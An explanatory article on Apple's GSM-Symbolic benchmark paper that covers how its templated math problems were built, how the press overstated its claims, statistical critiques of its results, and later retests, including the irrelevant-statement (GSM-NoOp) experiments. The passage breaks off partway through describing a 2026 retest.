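# Apple's GSM-Symbolic paper and the claim that AI fails grade-school math

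## What the paper claimed and how the press told it

In October 2024, six researchers, most of them at Apple, released GSM-Symbolic, a collection of grade-school math word problems for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the accompanying paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues reported that models answered fewer problems correctly when the researchers changed the names and numbers in a familiar problem, made it longer, or added an irrelevant sentence. They attributed this to the models only matching such problems to similar ones from their training, not reasoning through them. Much of the press reported that explanation as the finding, and several outlets added that a schoolchild would have done better.

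### The test behind the paper

GSM-Symbolic was built from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that even the largest models of the day scored poorly on it, although the problems are conceptually simple. According to OpenAI's announcement, each problem takes between two and eight steps, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, which appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

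The set has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Researchers who test a model on it usually show the model some solved problems first. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *GSM-Symbolic*, describe their own setup, which is a common one. The prompt opens with an instruction to solve the questions step by step, as an expert would. Eight worked examples follow, each with a question, a written-out solution and a sentence stating the final answer. Then comes the test question, with "Let's think step by step" already in place for the model to continue from. At every point the model takes its single likeliest next word, so the same prompt should give the same response each time. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were exceptions, because OpenAI gave outsiders no control over that setting. (These two were early reasoning models, which work through a problem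 at length before answering.)

Only the final number counts. A model that answers 72 to Natalia's problem gets the point regardless of its reasoning, so a model with a sound plan gets nothing if it makes one mistake in the addition.

GSM8K's popularity created a worry about what its scores mean. Its questions and answers are on the open web, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so test questions can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this data contamination. A contaminated model can do well by recalling a question, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, scores rose from 35% for GPT-3 to as much as 95% for the models of 2024. Either better models or leaked questions could explain that rise, and a single score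 on a fixed list of questions gives no way to tell which it was.

Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed this by generating new versions of the questions. A model that has only memorised the answer "72" will answer incorrectly if Natalia starts with 36 friends.

### What the authors measured and what they inferred

Five of the paper's six authors worked at Apple: Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Oncel Tuzel, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. The sixth, Hooman Shahrokhi of Washington State University, worked on the paper during an Apple internship. They posted it on 7 October 2024 to arXiv, a server where papers appear before peer review, and published a revised version at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference.

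They tested 25 models, ranging from small ones that anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The tests were these:

- They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each.
- They removed a clause from the questions, or added one or two, to make them easier or harder.
- They inserted a statement that sounds relevant and should not affect the answer, and called the resulting set GSM-NoOp.

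GSM-Symbolic measures the share of questions in each set that each model answers with the right final number. Explanations for those scores are interpretation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues mostly mark them as such. In the abstract they "hypothesize" that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". This is a stronger charge than contamination, where a model has seen the test question, because it also covers models that may never have seen the question and answer it by reusing the steps of similar ones. The authors allow that such matching goes beyond memorising words and can work on fairly abstract patterns of steps.

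GSM-Symbolic bases its hypothesis on a definition of logical reasoning as the process by which a human or a machine "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". Novelty separates reasoning from recalling memorised solutions and from mimicking steps met before. GSM-Symbolic compares this distinction to the Chinese Room, a philosophical thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding Chinese.

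Under this definition, whether a model is reasoning depends partly on its training data. Two models could write the same correct solution, but only the one whose training data contained nothing similar would be reasoning. Applying the definition strictly would therefore require knowledge of the training data, which Mirzadeh and colleagues did not examine. They inferred from falling scores that the problems were unfamiliar. They also repeatedly used the phrase "formal reasoning", which later became the most widely repeated, without defining it separately.

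GSM-Symbolic hedges its claims about reasoning unevenly. In the conclusion, the authors write that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". In the introduction, where they summarise earlier research, they state without qualification that models "fall short of true logical reasoning" and that the irrelevant statements expose "a critical flaw". A journalist reading quickly could take the unhedged version directly from the paper.

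In their preprint's abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the performance of "all models" declines when only the numbers in a question change. The published abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* corrects this to "the performance of models declines". The original wording was an overstatement because, in the paper's own chart, Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, got 74.0% on the original questions and 75.5% with new numbers. But "all" remains in the published list of contributions, which states that "the performance of all models drops" on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. The authors also cut a passage from the preprint's conclusion in which they expected the models' limitations to be more pronounced on harder mathematics.

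### Farajtabar's thread

Many of the lines readers now associate with the paper come from an X thread by Farajtabar, its last-named author. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reprinted the key passage in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*. Farajtabar wrote that the researchers "found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models", that the models' behaviour was "better explained by sophisticated pattern matching", and that the matching was so fragile "that changing names can alter results by ~10%!"

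The emphasis on names is odd, because GSM-Symbolic reports in its summary of results that models are fairly robust to new names and much more sensitive to new numbers. But a model that gets a problem wrong because Sophie has become Emma makes a better story than one that gets it wrong because the numbers changed. Farajtabar reinforced that story by asking whether a grade-school student's score would vary that much if only the names changed.

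In the thread, Farajtabar also asked, "Can scaling data, models, or compute fundamentally solve this?" and answered, "We don't think so!" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think*). Scaling, the industry's standard approach, means using bigger models, more training data and more computing power. Farajtabar expected it to produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners", a phrase The Decoder quoted. He said that coping with harder variations would probably take "exponentially more data".

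The paper offers little direct support for this forecast. Its appendix describes an experiment in which the researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 generated problems with one extra clause. The model got slightly better at problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a similar failure when they put the one-clause problems into the prompt as worked examples. They took both results to suggest that more training data will not improve reasoning, but added that the matter "warrants further research". The training experiment used only one narrow kind of extra data and varied neither the size of the model nor the kind of training. The forecast about models and compute was therefore mostly their judgement, though results from later models could prove it wrong.

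Farajtabar was also more careful in places than the most quoted lines suggest. Elsewhere on X, as the Los Angeles Times reported, Farajtabar called what the models do "still a [weak] type of reasoning", though not a genuine reasoning capability under other definitions. (The brackets are Farajtabar's.)

### From hypothesis to headline

Within a week, news sites were reporting the hypothesis as proven. AppleInsider ran its story under the headline *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed because they cannot reason*. The article wrongly credited the study with a conclusion from Marcus's post, that there is "just no way you can build reliable agents on this foundation". It also presented lines from Farajtabar's thread as the study's conclusion. On 13 October the discussion site Slashdot repeated the story, including the misattributed quotation, under a still stronger headline,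 *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability to Reason* (2024).

In *Apple Study Reveals Critical Flaws in AI's Logical Reasoning Abilities* (2024), MacRumors also used the thread's words in its account of the study without mentioning Farajtabar or X. The article said that Apple suggests combining neural networks with traditional symbol-based reasoning, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. The paper's conclusion calls for systems "capable of formal reasoning" but doesn't recommend this approach, which Marcus has advocated since 2001.

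Other outlets made the story about people. Notebookcheck's *Humans can easily outsmart AI according to Apple-funded study* appeared on 14 October, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested no humans. Notebookcheck repeated the preprint's sentence about "all models" and said that no model stood out. In their appendix, however, Mirzadeh and colleagues credit o1-preview with "very strong results on all levels of difficulty", except when irrelevant statements were added to the problems. PhoneArena's writer, who disclaimed being an AI scientist, reported that AI "couldn't achieve a stellar result when solving basic elementary-school math problems" and that it "just gives the illusion of 'reasoning'".

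The Los Angeles Times went furthest, with the headline "These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think, and possibly never will". The column opens with a problem from GSM-NoOp about a boy named Oliver picking kiwis, some of them a bit small. According to the columnist, readers who get it right have done "as well as the average grade school kid" and better than more than 20 AI models, which "consistently got it wrong". "Consistently" is too strong for GSM-NoOp as a whole, since o1-preview answered about 77% of the problems correctly. The columnist also wrote that the researchers posited that schoolchildren are much better at telling relevant information from irrelevant. The paper's remark about schoolchildren is instead that the authors would not expect a grade-school student with real understanding to vary so much when only the names change.

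The comparison with children started with that remark and Farajtabar's version of it on X. Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* quoted the question from the thread. BGR hedged with "if a new AI paper from Apple researchers is correct in its conclusions", but then said the changes "wouldn't fool kids", which no one had checked.

A few reports kept most of the hedges. The Decoder wrote that the results "suggest" the models mimic patterns, and that the high GSM8K scores "could be due to" test questions in the training data. It quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who called the paper "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile". It also mentioned a study pointing the other way and noted that people use words like "reasoning" vaguely. The German site heise said the paper was a preprint, and its headline, *Apple study: Logical thinking of AI hardly verifiable and "very fragile"*, is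 a fair paraphrase of "no evidence of formal reasoning". On IBM's news page, Brodsky wrote in *AI's mathematical mirage* that the models "may rely more on pattern matching", but then immediately quoted someone who thought the paper had "fundamentally proven that LLMs can't reason".

The paper and its coverage drew a very large audience for machine-learning research. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts critique of the paper's statistics, mentions "millions of views" across social media and the web. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest, was prompted by people sharing the results "triumphantly as recently as last week", as though they still applied to current models.

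## Changing the names, the numbers and the length of a problem

### How a question becomes a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues print a sample template based on a GSM8K question about Sophie, who gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls came in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 62 minus 48, or 14.

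To turn this into a template, the researchers replaced "Sophie" with a variable that a program fills from a list of names, and "nephew" with one that can be "nephew", "cousin" or "brother". The three counts became x, y and z, each between 5 and 100. The total can range from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. The researchers also required x, y, z and the answer to add up to the total. The program draws values at random and keeps only those that meet this condition. Because the written-out solution contains the same variables, every new question comes with its correct answer. In one version Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, the total is 238, and the answer is 90.

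Other templates have their own conditions, often that a division must give a whole number. The researchers read ten random versions of each template. After testing the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic divides the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one version of each of the 100 templates. A model gets a score on each set, and the average of the 50 scores is its GSM-Symbolic score. The natural comparison is with the model's score on the 100 original questions.

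### What new names and numbers did to the scores

In that comparison, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Of the 25 models in the full table, 22 scored lower on the new questions and three scored higher, including o1-mini, which rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. A bar chart in the paper shows a drop for every model it includes, but it measures from each model's score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions rather than just the 100 that became templates. Measured that way, o1-mini loses 0.6 points.

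For six models Mirzadeh and colleagues also show what happened when they changed only the names or only the numbers (average accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Original questions | New names | New numbers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
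| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names raised the average for five of the six models. Farajtabar's line about names altering results "by ~10%" must therefore refer to the gap between a model's best and worst sets, not to a drop in its average. Changing only the numbers lowered the average for four of the six. Oddly, Phi-3-medium's average did not fall with either change alone but fell 6.5 points with both.

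Some rows in the full table can't be right. Developers often release a model in two forms: a base model, which simply continues a text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow requests. For five such pairs, the table gives both models exactly the same GSM-Symbolic average and spread. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both have 25.6%, although the base model got 50 of the original questions right and the tuned one 33. Both versions of Llama3-8b have 74.6%, although the base model got 61 of the original questions right and the tuned one 74. Two different models would almost never agree this closely over 5,000 questions, so someone most likely copied figures from one row to the other.

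This matters because the two base models have the largest changes in the table. Gemma-7b seems to lose 24 points and Llama3-8b to gain 14. In 2026 another group of researchers re-ran 20 of the paper's open models, which anyone can download, and found neither change. Base Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the new ones, and base Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

### How much variation to expect from chance

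Mirzadeh and colleagues considered the variation among the 50 sets as important as the averages. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. The researchers found it notable that scores varied at all, since the steps needed to solve each problem stay the same.

But chance affects scores on a test of 100 questions. Suppose a model has an 82.1% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average, is then √(0.821 × 0.179 / 100), or about 3.8 points. The paper's figure for Phi-3.5-mini is 3.4. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 15 points for a standard deviation of 3.4 and 17 for one of 3.8. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap about as large as the one that surprised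 the researchers.

Most of the models give the same response to the same prompt, so the chance variation comes from which names and numbers the program draws. Some questions are also easier than others, and a template that a model always gets right adds nothing to the spread. This is probably why the observed figure is a little below the calculated one. Ivanova and colleagues made this argument in their ICLR Blogposts critique and concluded that the variation was not inherently surprising.

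### Whether the decline is real

In the same critique, Ivanova and colleagues tested whether the decline itself was statistically significant. For each model, they calculated how likely a gap as large as the observed one would be if the model were equally good at the old and new questions. By convention, a difference is significant if that probability is below 5%. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early instruction-tuned Mistral-7b) and one did significantly better (base Llama3-8b). The other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the suspicious rows. The remaining two, for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b, are falls of nearly 12 points each.

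But a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing happened. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 80% and 93%, so only a large fall would be statistically significant. Most of the scores did go down. To test the trend, Ivanova and colleagues picked one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to succeed and fail together. A difference this consistent would arise by chance 4.7% of the time with the largest model of each family and 7.8% of the time with the smallest. They called this some evidence of a decline, "albeit weak", and pointed out that it didn't show the cause. Either data contamination or slightly harder new questions would produce a decline.

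Mirzadeh and colleagues had instead found the change significant for nearly every model they charted, using a different test. Their test compares the average of the 50 new scores with the original score, which it treats as exact. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions and is just as subject to luck as any of the 50. The averages are so precise that almost any gap counts as significant. Under this test even o1-mini's gain of 1.5 points is highly significant, though two more correct answers on the original questions would have erased it.

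### The authors' reply

In a later revision of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would be "statistically non-significant" under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They add that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly from the start. But they reject the idea that a model has some fixed chance of success on every question.

Their alternative is a "true reasoner", which should solve either every renamed version of a question or none, depending on whether it solves the original, because a new name changes nothing that matters. They compare this to a student who scores 50% on a test of ten grade-school and ten high-school questions by always getting the grade-school questions right and the high-school questions wrong, rather than by tossing a coin on each. A true reasoner's score would therefore be the same on every renamed set. Gemma2-9b's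 scores vary, and it sometimes fails renamed versions of questions that it solved in their original form.

As a description of the models, this is partly right. On renamed questions, Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That falls between the 3.1 expected if the model had the same chance of success on every question and the zero expected if it truly reasoned. The 2026 re-run supports the same conclusion for questions with both names and numbers changed. Phi-3.5-mini was either always right or always wrong on 33 of the 100 templates, and Gemma2-27b, the most consistent of the 20 models, on 56. Their mix of right and wrong answers on the remaining templates is a lot of inconsistency for problems of this kind, and the critics' coin-toss calculation cannot show it.

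However, this reply defends the claim that models are inconsistent, while the criticism was of the claim that their scores decline. Gemma2-9b's average rose with new names, so it must have newly solved at least one renamed question for every one it newly failed. The standard is also all or nothing, so a model that solves 49 of 50 versions fails it, as does one that solves 25. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit in a footnote that humans vary too, through arithmetic mistakes or overlooked information, but say they believe this variation is "extremely small" on such simple questions. They cite no measurement of it. If some variation is compatible with reasoning, they need to give a figure for how much.

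### Arithmetic slips and reasoning errors

The grading is also a problem, because a wrong final number can come from a bad plan or bad arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues separate translating the text into operations from carrying them out, and would count only the translation as reasoning. The same early Mistral-7b failed at both steps on the problem about Valeria's toys. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted the total number of toys from 158 instead of the other way round, got −80, and answered that there was an error in the problem.

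Larger numbers make mistakes more likely, and the toy template uses larger numbers than the question it came from. Sophie's total was 62 and her answer was 14, but the template's ranges for those values start at 100 and 85, so it could never generate the original question. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values met each template's conditions. Sophie's numbers meet those conditions because they add up correctly, even though they fall outside the ranges.

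To see how much this could matter, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain addition problems and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include Sophie's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole 5.9-point decline on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b, which is better at addition, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is one template out of 100, so the result shows only that arithmetic could explain a decline.

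Mirzadeh and colleagues discussed arithmetic in an appendix to the conference version of their paper. They acknowledged that the new questions have more three-digit answers, but argued that models handle numbers of that size well. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b's solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small gap widens when a problem takes several calculations. With four per problem, Gemma2-9b would make no arithmetic errors on 95.7% of GSM8K questions and 93.4% of GSM-Symbolic questions. That is a difference of 2.3 points, while the model's score actually fell by 7.9. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of this model's decline, but not most of it.

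The 2026 re-run addressed the question across many more models. It used a statistical model that lets each question have its own difficulty, which is fairer than treating all questions as equally hard. Eight of the 20 models tested did significantly worse, and none did significantly better. Testing 20 models makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance, and after a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's decline was still significant.

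The re-run also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions are larger overall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the widest gap between two distributions, was 0.12. This means that, where the gap is widest, the share of numbers at or below a given value is 12 percentage points smaller in the new questions than in the old. After the researchers accounted for this difference, the decline was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

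They then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt to see what made the declines go away. Some versions had the model list the given quantities first. Others asked for a short computer program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The answers differed by model:

- Phi-2's decline persisted when the examples were reworded and vanished when it wrote programs, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic.
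- Gemma-2b's vanished when it had to list the quantities, as though it had been losing track of which number belonged to which object.
- Base Llama3-8b often gave no answer at all in the new verbal formats. The researchers suspect that following the format and solving the problem were together too much for it.
- Base Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b declined only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had no significant effect on them there. The researchers found no explanation for these two except patterns learnt in training.

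The hypothesis in GSM-Symbolic is still the best available explanation for two of the 20 models. Even for those two, it is inferred from their behaviour, and the researchers can't rule out that the models are just very sensitive to prompt format. They also didn't test GPT-4o or the o1 models.

Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) took 250 GSM8K questions and changed only the numbers. For each question, they made 1,000 easy versions with numbers up to 99 and 1,000 hard versions with numbers up to 9,999. They then had another language model rewrite each solution as a formula, with letters for numbers. They counted a wrong answer with a right formula as a calculation error, and a wrong formula as a reasoning error.

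Averaged over six models, calculation errors rose from 3.3% of all solutions on the original questions to 17.9% on the easy versions and 44.8% on the hard ones. Reasoning errors rose from 9.9% to 14.1% and 19.2%. Some of the rise in reasoning errors may be an artefact, because the rewriting worked only about 90% of the time and an incorrectly rewritten formula looks like a reasoning error. Still, new numbers seem to affect the choice of method as well as the arithmetic, which shouldn't happen to a solver that works out the method first and puts in the numbers afterwards.

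### Fewer clauses and more clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied how much there was to work out. One of their questions concerns a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after 10 minutes. A 60-minute call costs $31. Without the price drop it would be $36. With an extra clause, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. A second extra clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. These are the average scores for six models at each length, again in per cent:

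| Model | One clause fewer | GSM-Symbolic | One clause more | Two clauses more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9b | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

These drops are far larger than those from new names and numbers, and arithmetic errors can't account for them. In Gemma2-9b's solutions to the longest questions, 97.1% of the equations were still correct. At that rate, even if each question took eight calculations, about 79% of its solutions would contain no arithmetic errors, but it scored only 41.8%.

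It is less clear what the falls show about reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the number of steps grows steadily while the scores drop faster and faster, which fits their view that the models match patterns. But they also note that a clause doesn't necessarily add exactly one step. The phone discount requires a solver to finish the old problem, compare the result with $10 and then take a percentage of it. Longer problems are harder for anyone, so a decline alone doesn't show whether a model reasons weakly or matches patterns. And o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, hardly declined at all, which ought to count as evidence that it reasons if the falls count as evidence that Gemma2-9b doesn't.

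The researchers also argued from the spread of the scores, which widened as the questions got longer. They took this as a sign that finding a matching pattern was becoming much harder. Ivanova and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that the spread depends on the accuracy. The formula for the standard deviation multiplies the accuracy by one minus the accuracy, and that product is largest at 50%. The scores of a model that is nearly always right have little room to vary, and the spread must widen as its accuracy falls towards 50%.

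The spread should narrow again as accuracy falls further below 50%, and it does. Base Mistral-7b's accuracy fell from 17.4% with one extra clause to 5.5% with two, and its standard deviation shrank from 4.8 points to 2.6. If pattern matching simply got harder with length, there would be no reason to expect the spread to shrink. But the formula doesn't fit perfectly. For Gemma2-9b on the longest questions, it predicts a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, while the paper reports 6.0, and neither side explains the excess.

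Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on problems with one extra clause, and its score on problems with two fell, but the changes were modest. The chart's scale runs only from 62% to 66% for one extra clause and from 38% to 45% for two. The training also had little variety, because the 10,000 practice problems came from just 50 templates, with 200 versions of each.

Training models in the method of solving a problem has worked better, at least for changed names and numbers. *AbstRaL* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, to teach small models to write a solution in abstract symbols before putting in any numbers. Every model tested, from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, handled GSM-Symbolic's new names and numbers better after the training. Because an equation solver did the final calculation, some of that gain may come from better arithmetic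 rather than better plans.

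## Adding a sentence that should not matter

For GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that should not change a problem's answer, unlike the extra clauses in the phone-call problem. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) For the stronger models, these statements produced the largest drops in accuracy in the paper, and one of them became the paper's best-known example.

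### The kiwi problem and the scores

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the five small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185.

In both solutions, the models doubled the right number and added correctly, so the error was the decision to subtract, not the arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data included similar problems in which a remark like this did call for subtraction. They also often saw models treat "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. More generally, they suggest as a likely explanation that the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them, so a model could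 do well by using every number it was given.

These are the average scores of seven models, in per cent:

| Model | Full GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b (instruction-tuned) | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-27b | 89.7 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
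| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract refers to Phi-3-mini, whose accuracy fell 65.7 percentage points, from 83.7% to 18.0%. Relative to its original score, that is a 78% drop. Futurism reported drops of between 17.5 and 65.7 "percent", but those figures are also percentage points.

This difference affects the claim in GSM-Symbolic that newer models decline more than older ones. Phi-2 lost 45 points and its successor, Phi-3-mini, lost 66, but Phi-2 started with a lower score, and each model lost about four-fifths of its correct answers.

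The GSM-Symbolic score is the fairer baseline because the researchers built GSM-NoOp from the GSM-Symbolic templates. Compared with that baseline, the added statement lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 62.7 points, GPT-4o's by 31.8 and o1-preview's by 15.3.

Drops this large hold up against the statistical criticism that undermined most of the paper's smaller ones. In their ICLR Blogposts critique, Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions, and they called these results the most interesting in the paper for the debate about reasoning. Neither extra steps nor harder arithmetic can explain a loss of 30 or 60 points, because the correct solution to a GSM-NoOp question has the same steps as before and the same kind of numbers. Contamination can't explain it either, since the GSM-Symbolic questions were already new.

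### Worked examples that did not help

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to make the task easier by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight were GSM-Symbolic versions of the test question. The prompt thus showed the right steps eight times, and the test question differed only in its numbers and in the added statement. The scores of the models they discuss stayed within a standard deviation of their earlier scores.

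In another experiment, the eight examples were other GSM-NoOp questions, each with a solution that did not use the irrelevant statement. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

*GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the failure points to "deeper issues" in the models' reasoning that worked examples or further training would not easily fix. These experiments give some support to the claim about worked examples but very little to the claim about training, because the paper's only training experiment used problems with an extra clause that did matter. *Cutting Through the Noise*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested the effect of training more directly. It first added irrelevant variables to word problems and found an average relative drop in performance of about 26%, which would take a model from 80% to about 59%. It then trained two models, Qwen-2 and Mistral, on such problems,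 and their performance improved.

The same-question experiment is also unclear evidence of pattern matching. Eight solved copies of a question are about the best help a pattern matcher could get, because copying their steps with the new numbers gives the right answer. Ivanova and colleagues point out that failing with this help might therefore show that the models are bad at matching patterns within a prompt. Some models that were much weaker on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic improved markedly in this experiment. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this "a very notable observation" but don't discuss it further. Perhaps the weaker models copied the steps, while the stronger ones read the new statement and tried to use it.

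Patterns from training may outweigh patterns in the prompt, as the authors could reply. But then their hypothesis would fit equally well whether or not the model copied the examples, so the experiment could not support it.

### Whether the details are really irrelevant

A simpler objection to the whole test is that a sensible solver might think the added detail was there for a reason. People seldom mention facts irrelevant to their question, and school problems seldom include numbers that the solution doesn't need. A model that uses the detail may have reasoned properly from a wrong guess about what the questioner wanted.

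How good this objection is depends on the question. The paper prints three examples with the models' answers, and they differ a good deal.

The kiwi problem is fairly clear. It asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and nothing in it suggests that he threw any away. An answer of 185 is therefore hard to defend, even though the word "but" hints at an exception and a shopkeeper might set small fruit aside. In a single trial, however, the reporter who wrote BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* gave the problem to o1-preview, which counted all the fruit regardless of size.

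In the inflation problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are the current ones, so he pays 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. The model o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year ago. This answer would be wrong even if the listed prices were last year's, because today's would then be higher. The wording is still strange, since "assuming" normally introduces something the solver is meant to use.

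The bread problem is much more doubtful. A loaf of sourdough costs $9 and a muffin $3, and "we" buy ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if "we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Read strictly, the answer is 90 − 30 = $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and compared seven loaves with eight muffins, which gives 63 − 24 = $39. But the donation is a condition in the question itself, which naturally suggests that it should affect the answer. One of the two responses even states that it is finding the cost of what the buyers keep. Many teachers would accept that answer or rewrite the question.

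So the objection works well for one of the three printed examples, poorly for the kiwis and not at all for Liam's shopping. We can't tell from three examples how common each kind is in the full set. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not say how they wrote the added statements or whether anyone checked that readers would consider them irrelevant.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, made a related objection on X soon after the paper appeared. He praised the work but disagreed with its conclusion, and expected a little prompt engineering (rewording the instructions to the model) to fix most of these failures. Farajtabar replied that better prompts might help with simple distractions, but that harder ones could require exponentially more data.

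Barak's prediction is easy to test, and Ivanova and colleagues proposed almost the same experiment, which is to tell the model that "not all information might be relevant". GSM-Symbolic includes no such test. If that one line restored the scores, the models could evidently tell relevant information from irrelevant and had only misjudged the task. But showing a model eight worked examples, each solved without using one of its statements, gives it much the same hint, and this did not improve the scores of Llama3-8B or Phi-3. For those two small models, ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

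### A retest with audited questions

In March 2026 a group of testers tried to separate ambiguity from distraction by checking the added statements first. This retest is different from the one that re-ran 20 open models on new names and numbers. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the testers made their own version. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant but plausible numerical statement to each, using the three examples in Apple's paper as a guide. They then dropped the malformed questions, which left 945.

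They then had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, label each added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945, or 12.4%, to be truly irrelevant, although the testers had told Claude to avoid ambiguous ones. Here are some of the statements on either side of the line:

- Kept: a shop offers 15% off for purchases of 50 or more anchors, and the customer in the question buys too few to qualify.
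- Kept: four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, in a question about how many children there are.
- Removed: three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers".
- Removed: the same bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season.

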